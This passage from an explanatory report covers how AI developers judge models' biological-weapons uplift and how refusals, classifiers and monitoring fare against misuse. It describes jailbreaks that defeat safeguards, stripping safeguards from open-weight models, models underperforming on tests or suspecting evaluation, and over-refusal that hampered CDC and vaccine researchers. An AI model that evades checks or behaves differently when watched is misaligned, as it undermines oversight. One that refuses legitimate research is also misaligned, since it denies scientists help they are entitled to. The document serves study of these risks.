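| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | – | 4.0 |

Six more biologists, who had only the internet, wrote significantly worse protocols than the group with Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reads the average scores from Anthropic's chart as 27% of the available points for the control group and 68% for the model working alone. The group with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes than the group with its successor, Opus 4.6. The extra day may explain the difference, but it may also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

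Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. To see what that means, suppose that mistakes at the 18 places were independent and equally likely. Then

chance of a protocol with no critical failures = (1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸.

If failures are independent, an average of 1.8 critical failures gives a 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, chance of a complete protocol. The chance is about 0.7% at the Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3, and about 0.03% at the Opus 4.6 group's average of 6.6. A modest fall in the average could therefore mean that the chance of a complete protocol has risen more than twentyfold. But the independence assumption is crude, and there was no sign of such a rise in the trial. The best protocol in each of these two groups had two critical failures, so the newer model improved the typical protocol but not the best one. Anthropic adds that even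 a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

In the catastrophic-scenario trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and several outside experts graded each plan. Even one plan that someone could credibly carry out and that relied heavily on the model's help would have counted as a notable result, but the graders found none. They noted that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten participants had access to the model, so the trial could only compare it with earlier models, not with the internet alone.

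Mythos Preview scored higher on the automated tests. It got 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 57% on VCT, where experts average 22%. It did less well at designing DNA fragments that would both work and get past DNA suppliers' screening, a task on which earlier models had done better.

The only automated test aimed at CB-2 was a design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Mythos Preview received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that was not described to it. It had to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score as highly as possible. The data are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average,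 Mythos Preview beat nine-tenths of them on prediction and three-quarters on design, but it did not beat the best person on either.

### Why one threshold and not the other

The results from red-teaming, VCT and the long virology tasks passed the marks that Anthropic associates with CB-1, but the result from the virology protocol trial did not. Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. It wrote that it was hard to be confident either way, but that the model could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time. It therefore applied the CB-1 safeguards.

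Anthropic was in the same position a year earlier with Claude Opus 4, even after the weapons-acquisition trials, expert red-teaming and automated tests that its *System card* (2025) covers. More testing has not settled the question, perhaps because recent tests don't match it well. CB-1 concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, but the participants in the Mythos Preview trials had PhDs.

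For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on the weaknesses the experts found in the model. They said it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones, and that it rarely went beyond the published literature. No expert compared it to a world leader in the field.

The verdict also depended on how Anthropic read its own policy. The older wording of CB-2 still applied, and it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description because they made such teams more productive. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and it revised the wording the following month. The narrower reading is defensible, since a threshold that every useful model crosses is no use to a developer, but Anthropic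 adopted that reading while deciding whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold.

### Why Mythos 5 was harder to judge

Anthropic (2026) reached the same two verdicts in June for Claude Mythos 5, but called the CB-2 verdict "much less clear" than for previous models. Its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed that threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

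This result is what one would expect if access to the model can replace specialist knowledge. However, six teams are very few. If all six had been equally good, general teams would have had a 20% chance of taking the top two places, because three of the 15 possible pairs consist of two general teams. The result is compatible with no difference between the groups, and also with a small advantage for specialists that happened not to show. Every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it.

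Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In a second test from Dyno, models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Most other models did worse when they also received training data that could mislead them, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

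However, experts found that the model mostly recombined published ideas. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway, and it gave optimistic timetables that reviewers repeatedly made it withdraw. Anthropic ran a new catastrophic-scenario trial with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Close examination revealed critical gaps in every team's plan.

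Anthropic gave two further reasons for caution about the high scores. Models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the science and the models. The second reason is persuasive for CB-1 but much less so for CB-2, because a team with millions of dollars could hire people who know how to use a model well.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace most kinds of world-class expert, though it might in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the CB-2 wording that Anthropic had replaced a month earlier. Under the new wording, a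 model that speeds up experts does not meet the threshold unless it can also replace one.

The verdict made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic took much the same steps it would take for a model that had crossed CB-2. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted users access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. The public classifiers would not stop a sophisticated state from getting at the unguarded model, for example by stealing the weights, and Anthropic warned that a determined attempt by such a state might have a significant chance of success.

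### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's later models are somewhat more capable, but the verdicts have not changed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three general ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a submission. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or lower. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, lists gains of about two to five percentage points over the best previous Claude model on several biology and chemistry benchmarks, and a small loss on one. It says these gains are probably too small to trigger CB-2, which seems right.

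Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the latest exercises involved 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 in one about rare-earth metals. In the virus scenario, no submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for submissions written with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

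| Model | Date | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 safeguards applied | CB-2 not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed, but near the border |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed |
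| GPT-Rosalind-6 (OpenAI) | October 2026 | Rated High | Not rated Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Biology safeguards kept | CB-2 not crossed |

The table makes these models look more alike than they are. Anthropic thinks the risk from novel weapons was higher with Mythos 5 than with any earlier model, but a verdict of "not crossed" doesn't show that.

OpenAI and Google have relied more than Anthropic on benchmarks, which are written tests. Ho and Berg's 2025 review for Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares predate the current models and may have changed. Benchmark results were the only ones Ho and Berg could interpret clearly, because developers had published too little about their other evaluations for an outsider to know what a given performance meant. Anthropic's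 greater use of human participants makes its evidence reflect the real danger more closely, but also makes it harder to check.

Scores on a shared test allow a rough comparison between companies' models. SecureBio measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52% on VCT in April, the same month that Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview. The two models were therefore probably at a similar level in practical virology, regardless of how the companies' thresholds differ. The five-point gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability, because small changes in how evaluators run VCT can produce a gap nearly as large.

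When Anthropic updated its version of the test to suit newer models, the ranking of two models reversed. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59% on the new one.

### Small panels and subjective ratings

An independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic's case rests mostly on expert judgement, and the reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have been involved. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of these compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

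How much a small panel matters depends on the question. Anthropic's standard for Mythos Preview was that a third of experts should give the model a 4. Suppose that exactly a third of all suitable experts would do so. The chance that nobody on a randomly chosen panel does is then

(2 ÷ 3)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of experts.

If the model met that standard, the chance of getting no 4s from 12 experts would be about 0.8%, so the absence of 4s for Mythos Preview is fairly good evidence that it fell short. With three experts, the chance would be about 30%, so the same result from the chemists is very weak evidence. Anthropic does not choose its experts at random, and people who agree to test a model for its developer may be more or less impressed by AI than their colleagues.

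The results would still be subjective with more experts. The red-teamers rated the feasibility of scenarios they had helped develop. For Mythos 5.2, participants said in 27 of 32 answers that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, but people are poor judges of what they could have done without it, as the novices' shifting opinions in the laboratory trial suggest. The obvious remedy is a control group, which Anthropic used in its virology trial but not in its crop-disease exercise.

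It is also unclear what would change the verdict. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but complains that the scores rise with each model and that nobody outside Anthropic knows how high they would have to go. He doubts that the method would detect when a model did cross the threshold. Small increases make this harder, because each new model looks much like the last one, which Anthropic judged acceptable. The company publishes a mark for each automated test, but no rule for weighing those marks against the experts' opinions, which now decide the outcome.

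### Automated tests and elicitation

Automated tests no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, so they can't provide a check on opinion. Anthropic's mark for a notable score on VCT is the experts' average, which leading models passed long ago. The Mythos Preview card omits tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Anthropic also plans to drop the test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, because it doubts that a passing design would work in a living system. It has already changed that test's "high concern" mark. In June, the mark required a model to evade every screening method for one pathogen. By September, it required a model to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with every method. Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached even the "low concern" mark, so the change probably did not affect a verdict, but it makes results harder to compare over time.

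Some scores also depend as much on the marking scheme as on the model's ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first long virology task, below both Mythos Preview's 0.81 and the cutoff of 0.80. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn credit, and it sensibly did not treat the lower score as a loss of ability. Applying the cutoff mechanically would have made Mythos 5 look safer than Mythos Preview because its answers were shorter.

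Any model can look safer than it is when testers make too little effort to draw out its best performance, a problem called weak elicitation. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 focused on the RNA design task, in which people have two to three hours while the model has two hours of computing and one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). They estimated that those tokens cost $50 and that a suitable scientist costs $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, the human attempt costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers themselves estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

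The test is meant to find out what an attacker could achieve, so equal spending is not quite the right standard. CB-2 is about teams with millions of dollars, which could easily spend thousands on a single design problem, far more than the test's budget of $50. The reviewers suggest raising the budget or publishing how scores change as it grows. A graph of this would be cheap to produce and would show whether scores were still rising when Anthropic stopped.

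Anthropic has some evidence that the standard version of the task underestimates what a patient user could get from Mythos 5. In an additional version, it gave the model a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts with their scores. A patient user would also keep a record of earlier attempts. The model improved on every measure except its predictions across all sequences, and it improved especially at predicting the scores of the best ones. Anthropic changed the time, tokens and information together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

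Even a helpful-only model may not show its full ability on a test. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally considered refusing or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, though it believes this did not affect its conclusions. A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic was concerned about how well it could predict the model's behavior in real use, but the same problem could make a low score on a dangerous task less reliable.

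Other limits would remain even with perfect elicitation. Participants had 16 hours, whereas a weapons programme would have months or years. Anthropic could not make and test Mythos 5's designs, so the graders judged whether a plan looked workable. An expert may miss a fatal error or reject an unfamiliar idea that would have worked.

### What outsiders can see

The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although it let outside organisations test a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its exercises for Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants per scenario instead of nine, which partly answers the objection about small panels but not the one about independence.

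Outside organisations contribute to the biology tests. Deloitte ran a red-teaming panel for Mythos 5, Dyno graded the design tasks, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop-disease exercise. Because Anthropic does not do all of the marking, it is harder for it to bias the results in its model's favour. But each organisation worked on one part of the evidence, and Anthropic reported the results in its own system cards. None of the outside organisations published a judgement on whether the model had crossed CB-2.

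SecureBio has come closer to acting as an independent examiner. It helped develop several of the tests Anthropic runs, and it published its own results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI let it test before release. It has also written a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cite that report in describing a form of assessment they would like to see with every major release. An outside body would see all the unpublished data behind a decision, put follow-up questions to the developer and then publish its conclusions.

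Governments could demand this kind of access more easily than a non-profit can. According to Help Net Security, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI has published a good deal about biology, including the troubleshooting scores and the protocol-writing comparison described earlier. Those findings mostly concern leading models as a group, so they are useful for following the general trend, but the public can't learn from them whether AISI agrees with a developer's verdict on a particular model.

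In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the government body set up to test models by agreement with their developers. The government has also intervened more directly. Anthropic lists announcements that Mythos 5 had become unavailable, and later that the authorities had lifted export controls on it and approved renewed access for some American organisations. A government can evidently restrict a model without publishing an assessment of its capabilities.

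The only detailed figures behind a CB-2 verdict are the ones Anthropic chooses to publish, so nobody can yet dispute one the way outsiders have disputed Anthropic's position on a separate threshold, for models that speed up AI development. Anthropic would cross that threshold if models doubled the pace of progress. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and published an estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. thezvi used that estimate to argue that Anthropic could not confidently say it was below the threshold. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, although it based this on the progress it expected from future models.

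## How much misuse do refusals and filters stop?

Developers now apply biology safeguards to most of their leading models, so the danger depends partly on how much help a malicious user can still get. Refusals and filters stop careless attempts and push some persistent users towards weaker models. But by December 2025, AISI's experts had found ways to bypass the safeguards on every system they had tested, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

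### The layers, and what each can see

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse requests, running classifiers alongside it, and later detecting abuse and acting against the people responsible. Anthropic protects its models in much the same way.

The first safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests or to answer them only in general terms. General answers often suit dual-use biology because a student can learn how something works without getting laboratory instructions. The model can take the whole conversation into account, including a gradual drift from harmless questions to harmful ones, but it usually has no information about who the user is or what they asked in earlier conversations. OpenAI has begun to address this gap with a system, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that combines safety signals from separate conversations. It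 has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk.

A classifier is a separate program that can block a request before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it. Because it is separate, a trick that works on the model may not work on the classifier. But developers often build a classifier for one kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds less protected. AISI found biology much better defended than most subjects, though coverage within a subject could be patchy. Some systems answered certain malicious requests even when the user made no attempt to get around the safeguards. Classifiers also give no protection when they are off, and Anthropic had left its own off for contractors.

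Of these safeguards, monitoring covers the longest period. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains why OpenAI relies on it. Biology and security experts helped the company work out how someone might misuse its models, and concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of sustained use. OpenAI therefore looks for suspicious patterns over time rather than trying to block every question that might be dangerous. But by the time a developer bans an account, the user already has the answers and may return under another name. Monitoring also depends on stored conversations, which developers do not keep for every customer.

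Refusals and classifiers stop more misuse together than either does alone, but how much more depends on whether they miss the same requests. As a made-up example, suppose refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and classifiers stop 90% of the rest, so that 1% get an answer. But the requests that get past the model are likely to be the best disguised. If the classifier catches only half of those, 5% get an answer. Developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as each layer. OpenAI's plans for biology include attacks by outside experts, partly to find such gaps.

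### Counting refusals

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts meant to trick its models into giving dangerous help with biology, violence or hacking. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not do well on them just by recognising familiar attacks.

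OpenAI reports high refusal rates in all three areas. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement may be smaller, because prompts written to defeat earlier models tend to work best on those models.

A refusal rate of 91.5% also looks less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, then

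chance that every attempt fails = 0.915ⁿ, where *n* is the number of attempts.

That is about 41% for 10 attempts and 1% for 50. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this and one who repeats the same mistake will do worse. OpenAI therefore runs a harder test, in which the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models on this test as well. Both tests leave out the classifiers, so the complete system should be harder to defeat.

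Models refuse fewer requests when the subject is dual-use and the purpose is not obviously harmful. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench asks about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. Astra got 48.4% of the questions right, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the questions Astra refused, then

share of questions answered = 48.4 ÷ 63.5 ≈ 76%.

Refusals would then have withheld only about a quarter of the answers, so someone who wanted this kind of help could still have got much of it. Even with every refusal counted as a mistake, Astra scored above 36.4%, the score OpenAI uses to represent strong human experts.

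### Expert hours and the quality of answers

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. It compared two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The experts defeated the first in 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to defeat the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

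A 40-fold increase is real progress, but seven hours is still only about a day's work for a specialist. Each figure is a single result from one team, and another team might have been faster or slower. People can also reuse a universal jailbreak. If they use it for 100 requests, seven hours comes to about four minutes per request, and less if the finder shares the method. How quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

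Expert hours may also become a poorer measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, evaluators will need to count its computing costs as well as people's time.

Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public competition that AISI helped analyse, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks most of the variation comes from how much effort developers put into safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours.

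A jailbreak might make a model's answers too poor to be useful, so evaluators also need to check their quality. AISI's jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But AISI warns that getting a model to comply does not necessarily create a risk, because the answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

The best way to settle this would be a trial in which some novices had a model with its safeguards, some had the same model without them, and the rest had only the internet. Then

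share of uplift removed = [*p*(unguarded) − *p*(guarded)] ÷ [*p*(unguarded) − *p*(control)].

If 20% of the unguarded group, 13% of the guarded group and 10% of the control group succeeded, the safeguards would have removed 7 of the 10 percentage points of uplift, or 70%. Neither of the large novice trials described earlier made this comparison. Active Site switched off the classifiers for everyone who had access to models, and Zhang and colleagues did not include an unguarded group.

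### What participants and journalists found

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This figure is weaker than it looks because the standard questions participants answered after each task did not ask about safeguards. Instead, software searched their written comments for signs of difficulty and found some in 10.4% of cases. The remaining 89.6% includes anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

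The software was probably unreliable as well. It flagged refusals by a model in the comments of 24.7% of participants who had models, but also in the comments of 22.1% of participants who had no model.

The figure is also harder to interpret because most of the tasks were benchmark questions about virology or molecular biology, which developers might reasonably want a model to answer. Few refusals could therefore mean that the safeguards were working as intended. When the team gave the long virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. Participants had several models to choose from, so a refusal by one may not have delayed them for long.

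The novices' large gains on test questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues show that the safeguards of mid-2025 left a lot of dual-use knowledge within their reach. The team concludes that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations, but a study of people answering test questions can't support a claim that broad. The team also suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, since attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere. This would be hazardous because the model would also mislead honest researchers it misjudged.

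Journalists have described more alarming answers. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported on transcripts that biosecurity experts had shared with it. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that publicly available models had described several stages of an attack. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the experts were a small group who test products for AI companies. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that one of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, was testing a chatbot before its release when it told him how to carry out a mass killing. Another press investigation in July described experts getting worrying answers.

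The companies replied that such output was already public and was not enough to enable anyone to cause harm. The first claim is weaker, because public information can still take a specialist weeks to find and put together, and Anthropic's own testers said that Claude Mythos Preview could condense weeks of reading into one session. The second claim has more support, since few novices completed Active Site's core tasks even with the classifiers off.

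Transcripts alone can't settle the dispute, because they have no control group and the experts knew what to ask. The company could also still act on Relman's findings before release, so the released product may have behaved differently. The experts told the newspaper that a major attack remained unlikely, but that AI could make one easier for people with scientific training or malicious intent.

### Why intent is hard to read

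Even a perfect reader of text would struggle to tell a dangerous user from a legitimate one, because both can ask the same question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who ask about a sensitive subject means harm, and that a certain request is ten times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. Then

odds of harmful intent = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 10 = 1 to 10,000.

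A developer that treated everyone who sent this request as an attacker would be wrong about 10,000 times for each time it was right. Five independent clues of the same strength would bring the odds that a user is an attacker to about even, which is a reason to monitor accounts over weeks. In practice the clues are not independent, because an honest specialist in dangerous viruses will ask many alarming questions.

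Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that described five cases of worrying research, shows how this works in practice. Press coverage presented the cases as blocked attempts. Anthropic did ban accounts in all five, but its classifier stopped only some of the work:

| Research | What the classifier did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests | The operator of the platform regained access within days of a ban |
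| Weeks of planning for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the work off stronger models | The researcher got mostly clerical help from weaker models |
| Grant application on how a group of viruses evades immune defences | Let it through | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Computer design of molecules based on venoms | Let most of it through | The researcher's stated aim was new medicines |
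| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Let most of it through | The researcher asked for vague descriptions in progress reports |

The second case is the most encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with models in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that a stronger model would have helped much more. The safeguard reduced the help without ending it, and a count of blocked requests would not show that reduction.

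A classifier can let worrying work through without malfunctioning, as the application about immune defences shows. The researcher proposed to find genes whose removal would weaken a virus. Knowing which genes these are could support a vaccine, but it could also help someone preserve or strengthen their function. The venom and toxin projects mostly fell outside the classifier's purpose, which is to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

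Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Even perfect lie detection would not have revealed the programme's purpose from what those researchers said, because they believed it themselves.

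The user's behaviour and affiliation often made Anthropic suspicious. The grant application in the first case involved a military research institute, and all the users had evaded the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking those restrictions. A scientist doing the same work openly from a permitted country might have kept their account.

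Bans had limited effect in the first case. The operator ran a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When it returned after being banned, it sent sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the operator had described in innocent terms. The virus research also went ahead, and Claude helped edit its results.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such work is or how much of it goes unnoticed. Its 30-day check of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found mostly ordinary civilian science, though some of the work had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot both allow beneficial use and prevent harm in highly technical areas, and that it needs to know who its users are before offering them its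 most advanced biology capabilities.

### Open-weight models

None of these layers is secure once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then strip out trained refusals and switch off any classifier. RAND tested several open-weight models in a 2026 study and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was trivial and cheap, and within reach of many capable actors. AISI reached a similar view of the safeguards.

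Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. However, the protection did not necessarily survive further training on new data, so a user with the right data might be able to restore what the developer had left out.

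Dangerous abilities can also spread by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since first reporting the problem in February. It also found that a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but the concern is plausible because a model that learns to reason better can apply that skill to many subjects.

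For closed models, the existence of capable open-weight ones limits how much misuse a safeguard can prevent:

most a safeguard can prevent = success with the unguarded closed model − success with the best alternative.

Suppose that 10% of attackers would succeed at some task with the internet alone, 18% with an altered open-weight model and 20% with an unguarded closed model. A perfect safeguard on the closed model would then lower the success rate by 2 percentage points, not 10, because attackers could still use the open-weight model. If a new closed model raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, the same safeguard would lower it by 12 points. Safeguards therefore matter most on models that are much more capable than any a user can download.

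That lead may not last long. In cybersecurity, AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Biology may differ, but a similar gap there would give governments and scientists only months to prepare before a dangerous ability became freely available. AISI still considers such a delay valuable because it allows time to strengthen other defences.

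There are also practical reasons to keep protecting closed models that are only slightly ahead of open ones. Many novices would find a chatbot much easier to use than an altered model they had to run themselves. A company that hosts a model can notice and investigate suspicious use, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody may be watching someone who runs a model on their own computer.

Guerra thinks safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either, so developers should assume someone will get around any single protection. Anthropic's first case supports her view, since the platform's operator had the skill to return after a ban and could use other models when Claude refused.

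## What do refusals cost, and what can work alongside them?

Stricter filters could stop more misuse, but attackers are so rare that nearly everyone they blocked would be doing legitimate work. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

### The base-rate problem

Imagine a million requests about biology, 10 of them malicious, and a classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Then

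malicious requests caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

legitimate requests flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

The classifier flags about 10,000 legitimate requests to catch 10 malicious ones, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged requests is malicious.

The figure of 10 in a million is invented, but the real figure may not be much higher. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. That is less than one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users. The count presumably leaves out people OpenAI didn't notice, and it may include some who were only curious.

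A better catch rate barely helps. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would catch less than a tenth of one extra malicious request, whereas cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would spare 9,000 legitimate ones. With any given classifier, though, a developer usually has to trade one against the other. These invented settings show how that might look:

| Setting | Malicious requests caught (of 10) | Legitimate requests flagged | Wrong flags per catch |
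|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Moderate (90%, 0.1%) | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Lenient (50%, 0.01%) | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The best setting depends on how much harm a malicious request could do. A filter is worth having if

expected harm from answering a malicious request > cost of a wrong flag × wrong flags per catch.

If a wrong flag wastes $10 of a researcher's time, the strict filter is better than no filter when answering a malicious request would cause more than about $10,000 in expected harm. For a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, the answer would reach that threshold by raising the chance of the pandemic by only one in 100 million. For a single murder by poison, with a life valued at $10 million, it would have to raise the chance of the murder by one in 1,000.

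The last few malicious requests are the hardest to catch without flagging legitimate ones. Moving from the moderate setting to the strict one catches 0.9 more malicious requests but wrongly flags 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 10,000 for each extra catch. To justify the change, the expected harm per malicious request would have to exceed $100,000, ten times as much as before.

People who disagree about filters may therefore be disagreeing about which attacks to plan for. Transformer notes that the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra explains that she and her colleagues at RAND planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Anyone who gives such an event even a tiny probability will accept many harmless questions being flagged by mistake.

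The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up and that a blocked researcher loses only a little time. An attacker can often use another model, which reduces the benefit of blocking. During an outbreak, delaying a researcher could cost much more than $10.

### Documented over-refusal

Over-refusal means blocking or declining a legitimate request. Digital Trends reported an example in which Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't say what they asked or how much time they lost, so it is hard to judge how much the restrictions mattered.

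First-hand accounts describe similar problems. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes safeguards that restricted legitimate research, after Nigeria's government had called for Lassa fever vaccines. In the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous user reports that Claude answered questions about the virus itself but flagged the chat when asked about developing a vaccine. The anonymous report is unverified. People who get a useful answer seldom write about it, so such accounts show that over-refusal happens but not how often.

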